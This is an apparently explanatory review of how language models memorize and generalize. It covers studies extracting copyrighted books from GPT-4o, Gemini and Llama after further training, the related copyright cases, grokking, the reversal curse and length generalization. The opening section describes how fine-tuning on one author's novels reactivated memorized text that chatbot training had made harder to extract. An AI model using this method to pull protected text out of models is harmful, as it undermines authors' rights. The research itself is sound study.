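Liu and colleagues studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 using 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They trained the models further on some books and tested them on others, using prompts that described an excerpt without quoting it. After training only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced passages from books by more than 30 other authors. The longest passage exceeded 460 words. Before the extra training, GPT-4o had produced no match longer than 26 words.

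Murakami's novels do not contain the other authors' books, so the models must have learned the passages earlier. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had much the same effect, while training on machine-written stories led the models to reproduce almost no long passages. The researchers suggest that further training on text the models have already seen reactivates what they stored in pretraining.

The study's best-known result is that models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book, but this figure counts every match of five words or more, collected from 100 attempts at each excerpt. Models trained on Murakami and tested on other authors reproduced 48.5 per cent of a book on average by this measure, but more than three quarters of the matched words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6 per cent were in matches of 50 words or more, or about 3 per cent of an average book. Since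 even 10-token matches are unreliable, the short ones are weak evidence of memorization. For a few books, however, most of the matched words were in long passages. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words.

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after it turned the model into a chatbot, so the two versions can be compared. On the same five-word measure, the earlier version's output covered as much as 92 per cent of a book and included passages of up to 2,680 words. The chatbot's output covered between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent. Further training on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Chatbot training had therefore made much of the text harder to extract without removing it from the weights, so a failed attempt at extraction is poor evidence that a text is absent.

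### Famous books and ordinary text

Exact quotations from *Harry Potter*, *1984* and several other books can be recovered from trained models, contrary to Chiang's claim. But these books are not typical training text. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, and half of the 200 books in the open-weight study were chosen by hand.

Famous works also appear many times in the training data, as complete copies and as quotations. The seven largest models in the open-weight study all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote. Liu and colleagues found that coverage rose with the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The three models they tested, each from a different company, also reproduced largely the same books and the same words. This suggests that how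 widely a text circulates matters more than the model's design.

For most text, Chiang's description is closer to the truth. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, for example, it kept the characters, setting and mood of the opening scene, in which a young lord faces inhuman attackers in a frozen wood, but produced no block of text long enough to count as a copy. A reader who knew the book only vaguely might take the continuation for the original. The same model can reproduce other books much more closely, and GPT-4.1 reproduced much of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* nearly word for word.

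### Is a model a copy?

Copyright law can treat a copy inside a model separately from the copies a developer makes for training and from the text a chatbot outputs. The distinction matters most when a model is trained in one country and made available in another. Liu and colleagues explain that a British court has no basis to hear a claim about copying that took place only in the United States, but it can hear one about a model available in Britain if the model itself contains copies.

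Developers have denied that their models contain copies of training text. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models keep no copies of what they learn from and consist of large strings of numbers. Google said that no copy of the training data is present in the model. Consisting of numbers does not rule out containing a copy, because a JPEG file also consists of numbers and stores a copy of an image. The companies' statements reasonably describe how models treat most of their training text, but they do not fit the later results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro if they are meant to cover all of it.

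Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, accept that much of what models do is generalization, but argue that a model that has memorized a text is a copy of it in the sense used by copyright law. On this view, a model repeats the text because it has memorized it, and the copy exists whether or not anyone extracts it. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies, told The Atlantic for *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) that he was not sure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or holds instructions for making one on request.

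Compression theory does not distinguish between Lemley's two descriptions, because a compressed file is also data from which a program rebuilds a text. The legal difference could still be large, because if judges decide that the model contains a copy, plaintiffs could ask a court to order the model destroyed.

A court in Munich has taken a position close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's. Ahmed and colleagues report that in GEMA v OpenAI, a case brought by a German music rights organization, the court found that both extracted output and text memorized inside a model can be infringing copies. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was pending in January 2026.

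In November 2025 the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the judge ruled that the model was not an infringing copy, because it "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". The two courts considered different models and evidence, so their findings of fact need not conflict. Liu and colleagues think the English court might well have found a basis for infringement if the evidence had shown that the weights retained copies.

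American courts have focused on training and output. In 2025, judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, a defence to infringement, though with limits. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

The study of 200 books gives both authors and AI companies arguments in copyright cases. Cooper and colleagues, including Lemley, argue that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, since a derivative work does not have to include the whole original. Damages in the United States can reach $150,000 for each infringed work, and because Meta released the weights publicly, every download might count as distributing a copy. But the same results make it hard for authors to sue as a group. A class action requires claims that share common facts, and a model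 may have memorized much of one book and almost none of another by the same author, so each model must be tested on each book to determine whether it copied that book.

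## Small models that move from storing examples to learning a rule

Small networks trained on artificial data, like those of Maltoni and Ferrara, are useful because the experimenter knows both the true rule and every training example. Training also takes so little compute that the experimenter can repeat it hundreds of times, and the networks are small enough to analyze part by part.

### A delayed jump

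In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables. In one table, each row and column stands for a number from 0 to 96, and each cell holds the result of division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Each number is a single arbitrary token, so the input doesn't show that 12 is close to 13. The network has to learn how the numbers are related from the cells it sees.

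The researchers trained a network on half the cells, and within 1,000 steps it got nearly all of them right. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, so a test at 10,000 steps would have suggested that it had only memorized the training cells. Its score on that other half approached perfect only near a million steps. The researchers named this delayed improvement grokking.

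The network had more than enough capacity to keep storing the examples one by one. The training half contains 4,656 answers of 6.6 bits each, or about 31,000 bits, while 400,000 parameters could hold some 1.4 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain why this network moved to a rule, although Morris and colleagues suggested that models begin to share information between examples when they can no longer store them individually.

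The delay grows quickly as the amount of training data falls, while with more data, accuracy on the training and withheld cells rises almost together. In a table of ways to rearrange five objects, when the network saw 25 to 30 per cent of the cells, each 1 per cent less data added 40 to 50 per cent to the median time it took to generalize. The networks never learned some rules, such as x³ + xy² + y, for which they only memorized their examples even with 95 per cent of the table.

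### Addition by rotation

A high score on withheld examples does not show how a network gets its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of a network that had learned addition modulo 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and made 40,000 passes through them. Its accuracy on these sums soon reached 100 per cent, but its accuracy on the withheld sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes.

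Imagine a dial with 113 marks. To add 60 and 70, you turn the pointer by 60 marks and then by 70 more. It passes zero once and stops at 17, which is 130 − 113. The network does the same with sines and cosines:

1. The first layer converts the numbers a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. The middle layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the total angle, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb).
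3. The last layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

At any single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

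The wave patterns in the weights could have been a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also intervened on the network to test whether it used them. The sines and cosines of the five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the network's last hidden layer. Keeping only those directions halved the log-loss, and removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing.

This is abstraction as defined earlier, because one procedure handles every pair of numbers. It is not extrapolation, because the withheld sums are scattered among the training sums, and each number comes first in about 34 of the training sums. Rotation by five frequencies is not the only solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that simpler networks without attention layers used every available frequency, and that changing the training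 settings led to different mechanisms.

### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network had relied on them at earlier points in training. They deleted the frequencies from its output and checked whether it did worse on the training sums. They also kept only those frequencies and checked how well it did.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Reliance on the five frequencies | Log-loss on withheld sums |
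|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | None | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Grows steadily | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | High, while stored answers fade | Drops suddenly |

So the network spent 8,000 passes replacing its method while its loss on both sets of sums hardly changed. The stored answers probably masked the new rule's effect. The part of the network that holds them also gives arbitrary scores to sums the network has never seen. Accuracy jumps once those scores become too weak to override the rule.

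Grokking is therefore a sudden jump in performance caused by a gradual change inside the model. But the researchers had to know the final rule to measure that change, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

### Why a rule can displace stored examples

It may seem odd that training replaces a method that already gets every training example right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

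total loss = log-loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its log-loss by becoming more confident. This usually takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages, so training favours whichever mechanism gives the most confidence for a given weight norm.

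Weight norm involves the same trade-off as description length. Storing answers takes a larger weight norm with every added example, but the norm needed for a rule does not grow, so above some critical number of examples the rule needs a smaller norm. The network still stores answers first because it learns them faster than the rule.

To test this, the researchers trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. With more examples, these networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same level of confidence. In networks that used the rotation rule, the number of examples did not affect the weight norm needed.

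The theory also predicts an effect nobody had reported, called ungrokking. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on only a few of the same sums, storing those sums becomes more efficient than using the rule, and the network should lose the rule. In experiments, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100 per cent to almost zero once the subset was small enough, and the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The network had seen no wrong answers and no new examples. Predicting this result in advance supports the theory much more strongly than explaining it afterwards would have.

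Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the million-step run on division did not use it, but the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without it or a similar restraint. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has a similar but weaker bias. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

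Researchers have also tracked the trade-off in bits. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measured how far networks could be compressed as they trained, and found that their complexity rose and then fell. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, argue that weight norm is a poor measure of complexity. Doubling every weight doubles the norm but hardly lengthens the compressed file. Since weight decay acts on the norm, the fall in complexity may be a consequence of grokking rather than its cause.

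### How model size affects the delay

Song and Ye measured the speed of each process separately, using networks that learned division modulo various primes. Generalization time is the number of passes a network needs to get 99 per cent of withheld problems right. Memorization time is the number it needs to learn 99 per cent of an equal quantity of random answers. The second depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill:

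memorization time ≈ 12 · e^(11.1 · f)

Memorizing the answers takes about 3,100 passes if they would fill half the network's capacity, but 37 if they would fill a tenth. Larger networks therefore memorize the same data much faster. They also generalize faster, but the gain is smaller.

For a given prime, the smallest networks learned neither the examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule with no delay, because generalizing took them less time than memorizing. The largest memorized first and grokked later. Ranking the ten primes by the network size at which the two times were equal gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988), although grokking typically began in networks about 32 per cent smaller than the equal-time size.

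The researchers then extrapolated to larger primes. Memorizing a larger table takes longer, but generalizing from it does not, so the range of model sizes that grok should shrink. Their formulas predicted that above a prime of about 168, no model size would grok in all ten runs. They found five exceptions between 173 and 191 and none at 193, 197 or 199, so the trend was right but the cut-off was approximate. The formulas need refitting whenever the training settings change.

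By the estimate of capacity, some of the networks that scored nearly 100 per cent on both training and withheld problems were slightly too small to have stored the training answers. This is fairly direct evidence that the rule takes up less room than the answers. Other networks had room for every answer but learned the rule immediately, so a network does not have to memorize its examples before it can generalize.

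### Grammar first, examples later

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, September 2026) reports the reverse of the order seen in grokking. The researchers invented a language with 60 tokens in six categories of ten, called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every string has six tokens, with one each from A to E in that order and a U token at the start or the end. The researchers trained networks on half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE sequences, combining each with every U token in both positions to make a million strings. They tested the networks on 5,000 sequences that were not in the training data.

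Because the grammar is known exactly, so is the log-loss that each state of knowledge would produce:

no knowledge: 6 · log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per string

grammar only: 1 + 6 · log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits per string

The extra bit in the second line specifies whether the U token comes first or last. Learning the grammar lowers the loss on both familiar and new strings, but not below 20.93 bits on average. If the loss on familiar strings falls below that, the network must hold information about which strings it has seen. Real text has no such baseline, so Morris and colleagues needed a reference model.

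Even a network that had stored the exact list of a million training strings would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits for each, only 1 bit below the baseline. The loss on new strings, however, can rise without limit as the network shifts probability towards the training strings.

In all three networks that the researchers trained, the loss on familiar and new strings at first fell together towards 20.93 bits. What happened over the rest of the million training steps depended on size. (The parameter counts below are estimates from the networks' dimensions, and the capacities assume 3.6 bits per parameter.)

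| Network | Parameters | Capacity in bits | Later in training | Familiar strings more probable than an average new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 8 numbers per vector | 2,000 | 7,000 | Both losses stay near the baseline | Slightly over 50% |
| 2 layers, 32 numbers | 30,000 | 110,000 | Familiar strings fall below it, new ones rise above it | About 88% |
| 4 layers, 64 numbers | 200,000 | 700,000 | The same, but much more strongly | Nearly 100% |

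A complete record of which sequences were in the training half takes about 100,000 bits. The smallest network had far too little capacity for it, the middle one had barely enough, and the largest had more than enough. Yet the largest also learned the grammar first, so it did not have to fill its capacity before it generalized.

The early agreement between familiar and new strings is less striking than it looks, because the network sees no string twice until it has completed one pass through the data, which takes about 7,800 steps. A second experiment, with only 8,000 training strings, partly answers this objection. In those strings, a token from category M was always followed by one from N, and a token from P by one from Q. The largest network had learned these categories by step 300, less than three passes into training.

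In that experiment the researchers also fed the networks artificial vectors lying between the average M token and the average P token. Early in training, vectors near the M end led the networks to predict N, those near the P end led them to predict Q, and the predictions changed smoothly in between. This resembles the continuous space that Chollet describes. After very long training, heavy memorization had destroyed this structure in the largest network, which could no longer interpolate between tokens. Even the average M vector no longer led it to predict N, although real M tokens usually still did.

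Wang and colleagues used no weight decay, so nothing pushed the larger networks to discard stored examples. Their grammar is also easy to learn because each token appears in many strings. Both conditions favour learning the rule before the examples, so the results do not necessarily conflict with grokking.

### Rules and stored examples in one network

Near the critical number of examples, storing answers and using a rule are about equally efficient, so a network might do both. To look for such mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums modulo 113. At least six ended up generalizing only partly, long after they had fitted their training sums, and one of these settled at 83 per cent accuracy on new sums. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the training data before improving further.

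The middle network in the grammar study also combined memorization with abstraction. It tended to give higher probabilities to strings it had seen, but it rated some new strings as more probable than some familiar ones. Memorization and abstraction can therefore coexist in one network and even contribute to the same answer.

### From small tasks to web text

The network that learned addition by rotation trained on each sum 40,000 times. A large language model trains on most of its text about once, and predicting that text takes many skills, including spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect a sharp jump in test accuracy only when a network can either store examples, which it learns to do quickly, or use a rule, which it learns slowly, with no options in between. A language model can probably learn many intermediate mechanisms, each at its own speed.

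Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the change from storing examples to learning a rule in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. They tested ten copies, saved at equal intervals during pretraining, on mathematics, code, common sense and science. The model improved at different times on different skills, rather than in a single jump. Scores in mathematics and code began to rise only after the log-loss had settled on many training passages, while scores in common sense and science began to rise after it had settled on far fewer. In mathematics, the later the loss on a group of passages settled, the longer the model took to improve on related test questions.

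The study is weaker evidence on whether each change is sudden. The researchers grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and this grouping partly produces the sharp rise within each group. They also call a passage memorized when its loss is low and stable, but they acknowledge that in a single pass through the data, a low loss can come from general knowledge of the language. The delay they found may therefore not be a change from storing examples to learning a rule.

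The model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. After the loss had settled, related passages took increasingly similar routes. The correlation between route similarity and test scores was stronger than 0.9 in all four subjects. You would expect this if the model were replacing separate procedures with shared ones. But the correlations come from at most ten copies of one model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly.

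Small tasks show that training can lead a network to a general rule even when it has room to store every example, but they can't show how often this happens with web text. Unlike modular addition, ordinary text has no single exact rule that covers every case. Nobody knows how many examples of a given skill the web contains, or how many a large model would need before learning a rule became more efficient than storing them. Even for addition, we can only find out how a full-scale model does it by examining that model.

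## Controlled tests of transfer to new forms, combinations and lengths

The sums withheld in the grokking experiments had the same form as the training sums. Researchers who control the training text can set a harder test by changing one thing on purpose, so that if the model fails, they know what was new to it. They can ask for a fact from the training text in new words, a conclusion that no training example states, or the answer to a longer problem than any in training.

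### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

Before using invented biographies to measure capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li used them to test whether a model can answer questions about a text it has memorized. They described each of 100,000 people in six sentences, each stating one fact. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies until it predicted these facts almost perfectly. Then they trained it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it with the same types of question about the other half, whose biographies it had also read.

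| What the model had read about each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, same order | 41 |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

With one biography per person, more than half of the few correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model five times larger also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

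To see why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned that someone with a particular birth date, home town and degree works at Meta. A question supplies only the person's name, so the model lacks the other details that preceded the employer in training. When the model had trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, the classifier could read nearly all the facts as soon as the model had seen the name.

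Only some people need varied descriptions. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five shuffled biographies each, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar transfer in a model that had to recall facts from its weights in response to examples in a prompt. Practice with some people or things improved its recall for others, and the improvement grew with the number it had practised on.

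The failure also depends on when the model is trained on questions. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even though the training data had only one biography of each person. Web text mixes questions with statements and repeats important facts in many forms, so the worst case in the table should mainly affect obscure facts.

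Answering questions that require a further step is harder. In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li used models that could state everyone's birth month and asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. The models failed even after 25,000 practice questions, although there are only twelve months to sort. They succeeded when they wrote down the month first, but practicing this way did not help them answer without writing it. GPT-4 had the same difficulty with real celebrities, but it could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing out the sum. The difficulty therefore lies in applying an operation to a fact stored in the weights. This limits many recent models less in practice because they write out intermediate steps.

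### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" often can't say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They invented facts of this kind, wrote each one in 30 ways and trained GPT-3 further on them. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model could name the person from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When they put the name first, it never gave the correct name, and it gave that name no higher probability than a random one from the same set.

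The 30 wordings all kept the same order, so they did not help. Training on other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible, did not help either. Yet models have a usable rule for reversing statements and easily apply it to a fact in the prompt, but training on a fact does not apply the rule to it.

Berglund and colleagues saw a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training text. A fair test also needs a relation that can be inverted. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence, such as "a violin is an instrument", does not always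 give a valid statement.

The usual explanation is the training objective, since a model that reads from left to right is trained to predict the description from the name but never the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On a reversal task, Llama scored 0 per cent, while GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 per cent. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks.

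In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked whether such remedies lead a model to store one fact that it can use in both directions. They trained models to restore hidden parts of each sentence. In tests on invented celebrities, BERT-Large, which reads in both directions, then answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions correctly, and Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right, answered 45.0 per cent. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that answered the reversed question. The models needed training in the reverse lookup, even though the sentences kept their original order.

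Inside the models, the vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A simple classifier also could not reliably tell whether the difference between two vectors came from a fact and its reverse or from two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored the fact and its reverse as two entries. Their classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the entries may still be linked in a more complicated way.

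One apparent exception to the need for reversed practice comes from *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. The training data stated who each woman's husband was, with the addition of seemingly uninformative sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". These additions raised accuracy on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" from about zero to about 50 per cent. Accuracy was near 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers, but only 10 per cent for names of three tokens.

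Ma and colleagues see this as a way to encourage models to learn higher-level rules. I think the added sentences contribute more to the result than that suggests. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" already makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife, and the model only has to put Bob in place of "Alice's husband". When the researchers used the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts. Even with the sentences about wives, it first learned a shortcut and answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Still, no training sentence went from Bob to Alice, so the correct answers required some inference across examples.

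### Facts that no training example states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied such inferences in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five large cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 to predict each one's distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. A training example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No example included the city's real name, and no single distance was enough to identify it. When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. They also gave the city's local food a probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

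The same models estimated distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres but did worse on cities closer than 2,000 kilometres. The researchers suggest that the models struggled to give distances outside the range they had practised. A model could therefore infer that the city was Paris and still fail at the less impressive task of estimating its distance from a nearby city.

In another test, models trained only on inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write the function as a line of code. They could do this even for unusual functions such as x + 883, but did less well on functions that combined multiplication and addition. The models could also find an input from an output, although they had been trained only to find outputs from inputs. The researchers think the reversal curse did not appear here because the models had already learned how to invert functions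 in pretraining, while a marriage between two invented people is arbitrary.

The models probably drew these conclusions during training, because they did worse when given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt. Writing out their reasoning might have helped, but the researchers did not let them. Training may give "City 50337" an internal vector close to the one for Paris, since that vector already produces the right distances, but the study didn't test this. If so, the models would have recognized a familiar concept under a new label without having to form a new concept.

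The models' limits fit this reading. Models beat the baseline but still did poorly when the hidden structure was a pair of functions with no label. They could combine two functions they had learned separately, but beat the baselines by only 6 points for composition and 20 for addition and subtraction. Treutlein and colleagues built special training sets for each hidden fact, whereas ordinary text would scatter the clues among much irrelevant material.

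Later experiments found that models make inferences about behaviour as well as facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two of these experiments, both by Betley and colleagues. A model trained on examples of insecure code could describe the code it wrote as insecure. Another, trained to give 19th-century names for birds, began to act in general as if it were living in the 19th century. The second model generalized more broadly than its training examples required, whereas models that fail at reversal miss conclusions that follow logically from their training data.

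### New tasks in the prompt

In-context learning offers a different test, because the prompt itself can contain a task that training never included. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, counted how many training tasks a model needs before it can solve new ones. Each task was a list w of eight numbers, and the model had to predict

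y = w · x + noise

where x is another list of eight numbers and w · x multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results. A prompt contained up to 16 examples that used the same w, which the model never saw directly.

If training uses M tasks, w₁ to w_M, the best possible strategy on those tasks is to compare the prompt with all of them and take a weighted average:

estimate of w = Σ pᵢ · wᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

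Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is literally interpolation between stored tasks. The alternative, ridge regression, calculates w from the examples in the prompt without stored tasks. It does slightly worse on the training tasks but works for new ones.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the weighted average and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. When the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, extra examples of the same tasks made the network more like the weighted average. Above that threshold, they made it more like ridge regression, even though the weighted average would have minimized its training loss.

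A lack of storage probably doesn't explain the change. The network had about 1.6 million parameters, calculated from its dimensions. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could have stored 32,768 tasks with about 22 bits for each number. But it may not have had enough computation to compare a prompt with that many tasks. Weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed for the change, and larger networks needed more tasks. This is expected if weight decay and network size both affect how easily a network can rely on a stored list.

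The new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so solving them is not extrapolation under the coverage definition. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) tested functions outside the families in the training data, and in-context learning failed on them. The two studies are consistent, because a network can learn a method that solves any problem of a familiar family without learning one for other families.

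### Longer problems and new combinations

Length generalization means success on longer inputs than any in training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports that it varies from problem to problem and that model size and the number of training examples often do not determine it. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that generalizing to much longer inputs remains hard to achieve reliably, even when researchers carefully tune how the model represents token positions.

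Short examples may not determine the rule. For example, two programs might both add numbers of up to ten digits correctly, but one might stop carrying beyond that. No number of ten-digit sums would reveal the difference, but a single eleven-digit sum that requires carrying would. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers (the type of network behind current language models) use numbers of fixed precision and agree on every input up to a certain length, they agree on inputs of all lengths. Training examples therefore have to be long enough to show all of the target's behaviour, and a few long ones can help more than many short ones. The simplest version of the result assumes that the model fits every possible input up to that length, but real training sets never contain all of those inputs.

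It is less certain which rules a transformer is likely to learn. Zhou and others, cited in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026), conjecture that if a task can be solved at every length by a short program in RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer, then a transformer should be able to learn a solution that extends to longer inputs. The 2026 paper itself shows conditions under which models that each perform one task can be merged into a model that performs both together, including at new lengths. But the component models must already work at those lengths, so merging them doesn't solve the problem of extending to longer inputs.

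*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested whether writing out steps, which turns a long problem into a series of short ones, helps models solve problems unlike those in training. The researchers trained models from scratch in an artificial environment where they controlled all the data, then changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning worked on problems like those in training but failed on others, and the researchers call it a "brittle mirage". They argue that the models reproduced the form of reasoning they had seen instead of applying a general method.

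Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, propose how such failures can arise. A model that writes out its steps can see everything it has written so far. If, in training, an early line of the solution happens to predict the answer to a later step, the model can learn to copy from that line instead of doing the step. It will then fail on problems where the line no longer predicts the answer. The model could also learn the correct rule, but training favours whichever solution is simpler. Solving each subtask in a separate context that contains only what the subtask needs removes the shortcut.

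The study of low-precision transformers took a related approach to Sudoku, in which the model worked in segments of limited length. Test segments were about as long as training segments, but the total reasoning was orders of magnitude longer. The paper acknowledges that this is much easier than true length generalization. Both methods break a long problem into pieces of a length the network has seen in training, so the whole system can exceed its training lengths without requiring the network itself to do so.

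### Small models and large ones

Many of these networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, so their failures may not carry over to models trained on trillions of words, though this concern is stronger for some experiments than others. Berglund and colleagues found the reversal curse in GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and larger models did no better. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar biography results with a billion parameters and 20 million people, and cite a later study that confirmed them on a pretrained Llama 7B. Inference across training examples, by contrast, seems to improve with scale. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, although the two models may differ in more than size.

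The objection is strongest against the study by Zhao and colleagues. A network trained only on artificial problems has no other knowledge to use when the problem changes, whereas GPT-3.5 could apparently use what it knew about inverting functions. The failure shows that practice in writing steps is not enough to produce a general method, but it does not establish what a large model does after training on mathematics, code and ordinary prose.

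### Which variety matters

More varied training data helps with most of these kinds of novelty, but only if it varies the right thing. New wordings and sentence orders taught models to retrieve a fact from a name, and this carried over to people whom the training text described only once. Showing models some facts in both directions did not teach them to reverse the others. This may be because the two tasks require the model to store different things. Biographies and questions both start from the person's name, so a model that has learned to attach facts to names can do so for everyone. A reversed question starts from the description, and ordinary training on a sentence that begins with the name does not teach the model to retrieve the name from the description.

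Similarly, a network trained on thousands of tasks from one family learned a method that worked across that family but not beyond it, and adding short examples often does little to improve performance on long ones. Models can therefore handle new tasks from a familiar family, new questions about well-described facts and some conclusions that link a new label to a known concept. They are unreliable when a question reverses the direction in which they learned a fact, or when training included no tasks from the same family or no problems of similar length.

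## Whether accuracy depends on closeness to the training data

Most people use models that companies did not train for controlled experiments, so researchers need other methods to test whether those models depend on familiar material. If the training text is public, researchers can count how often something occurs in it and compare that count with the model's accuracy. They can also trace answers to particular documents, or change a familiar task and measure how far accuracy falls.

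### Common numbers and rare ones

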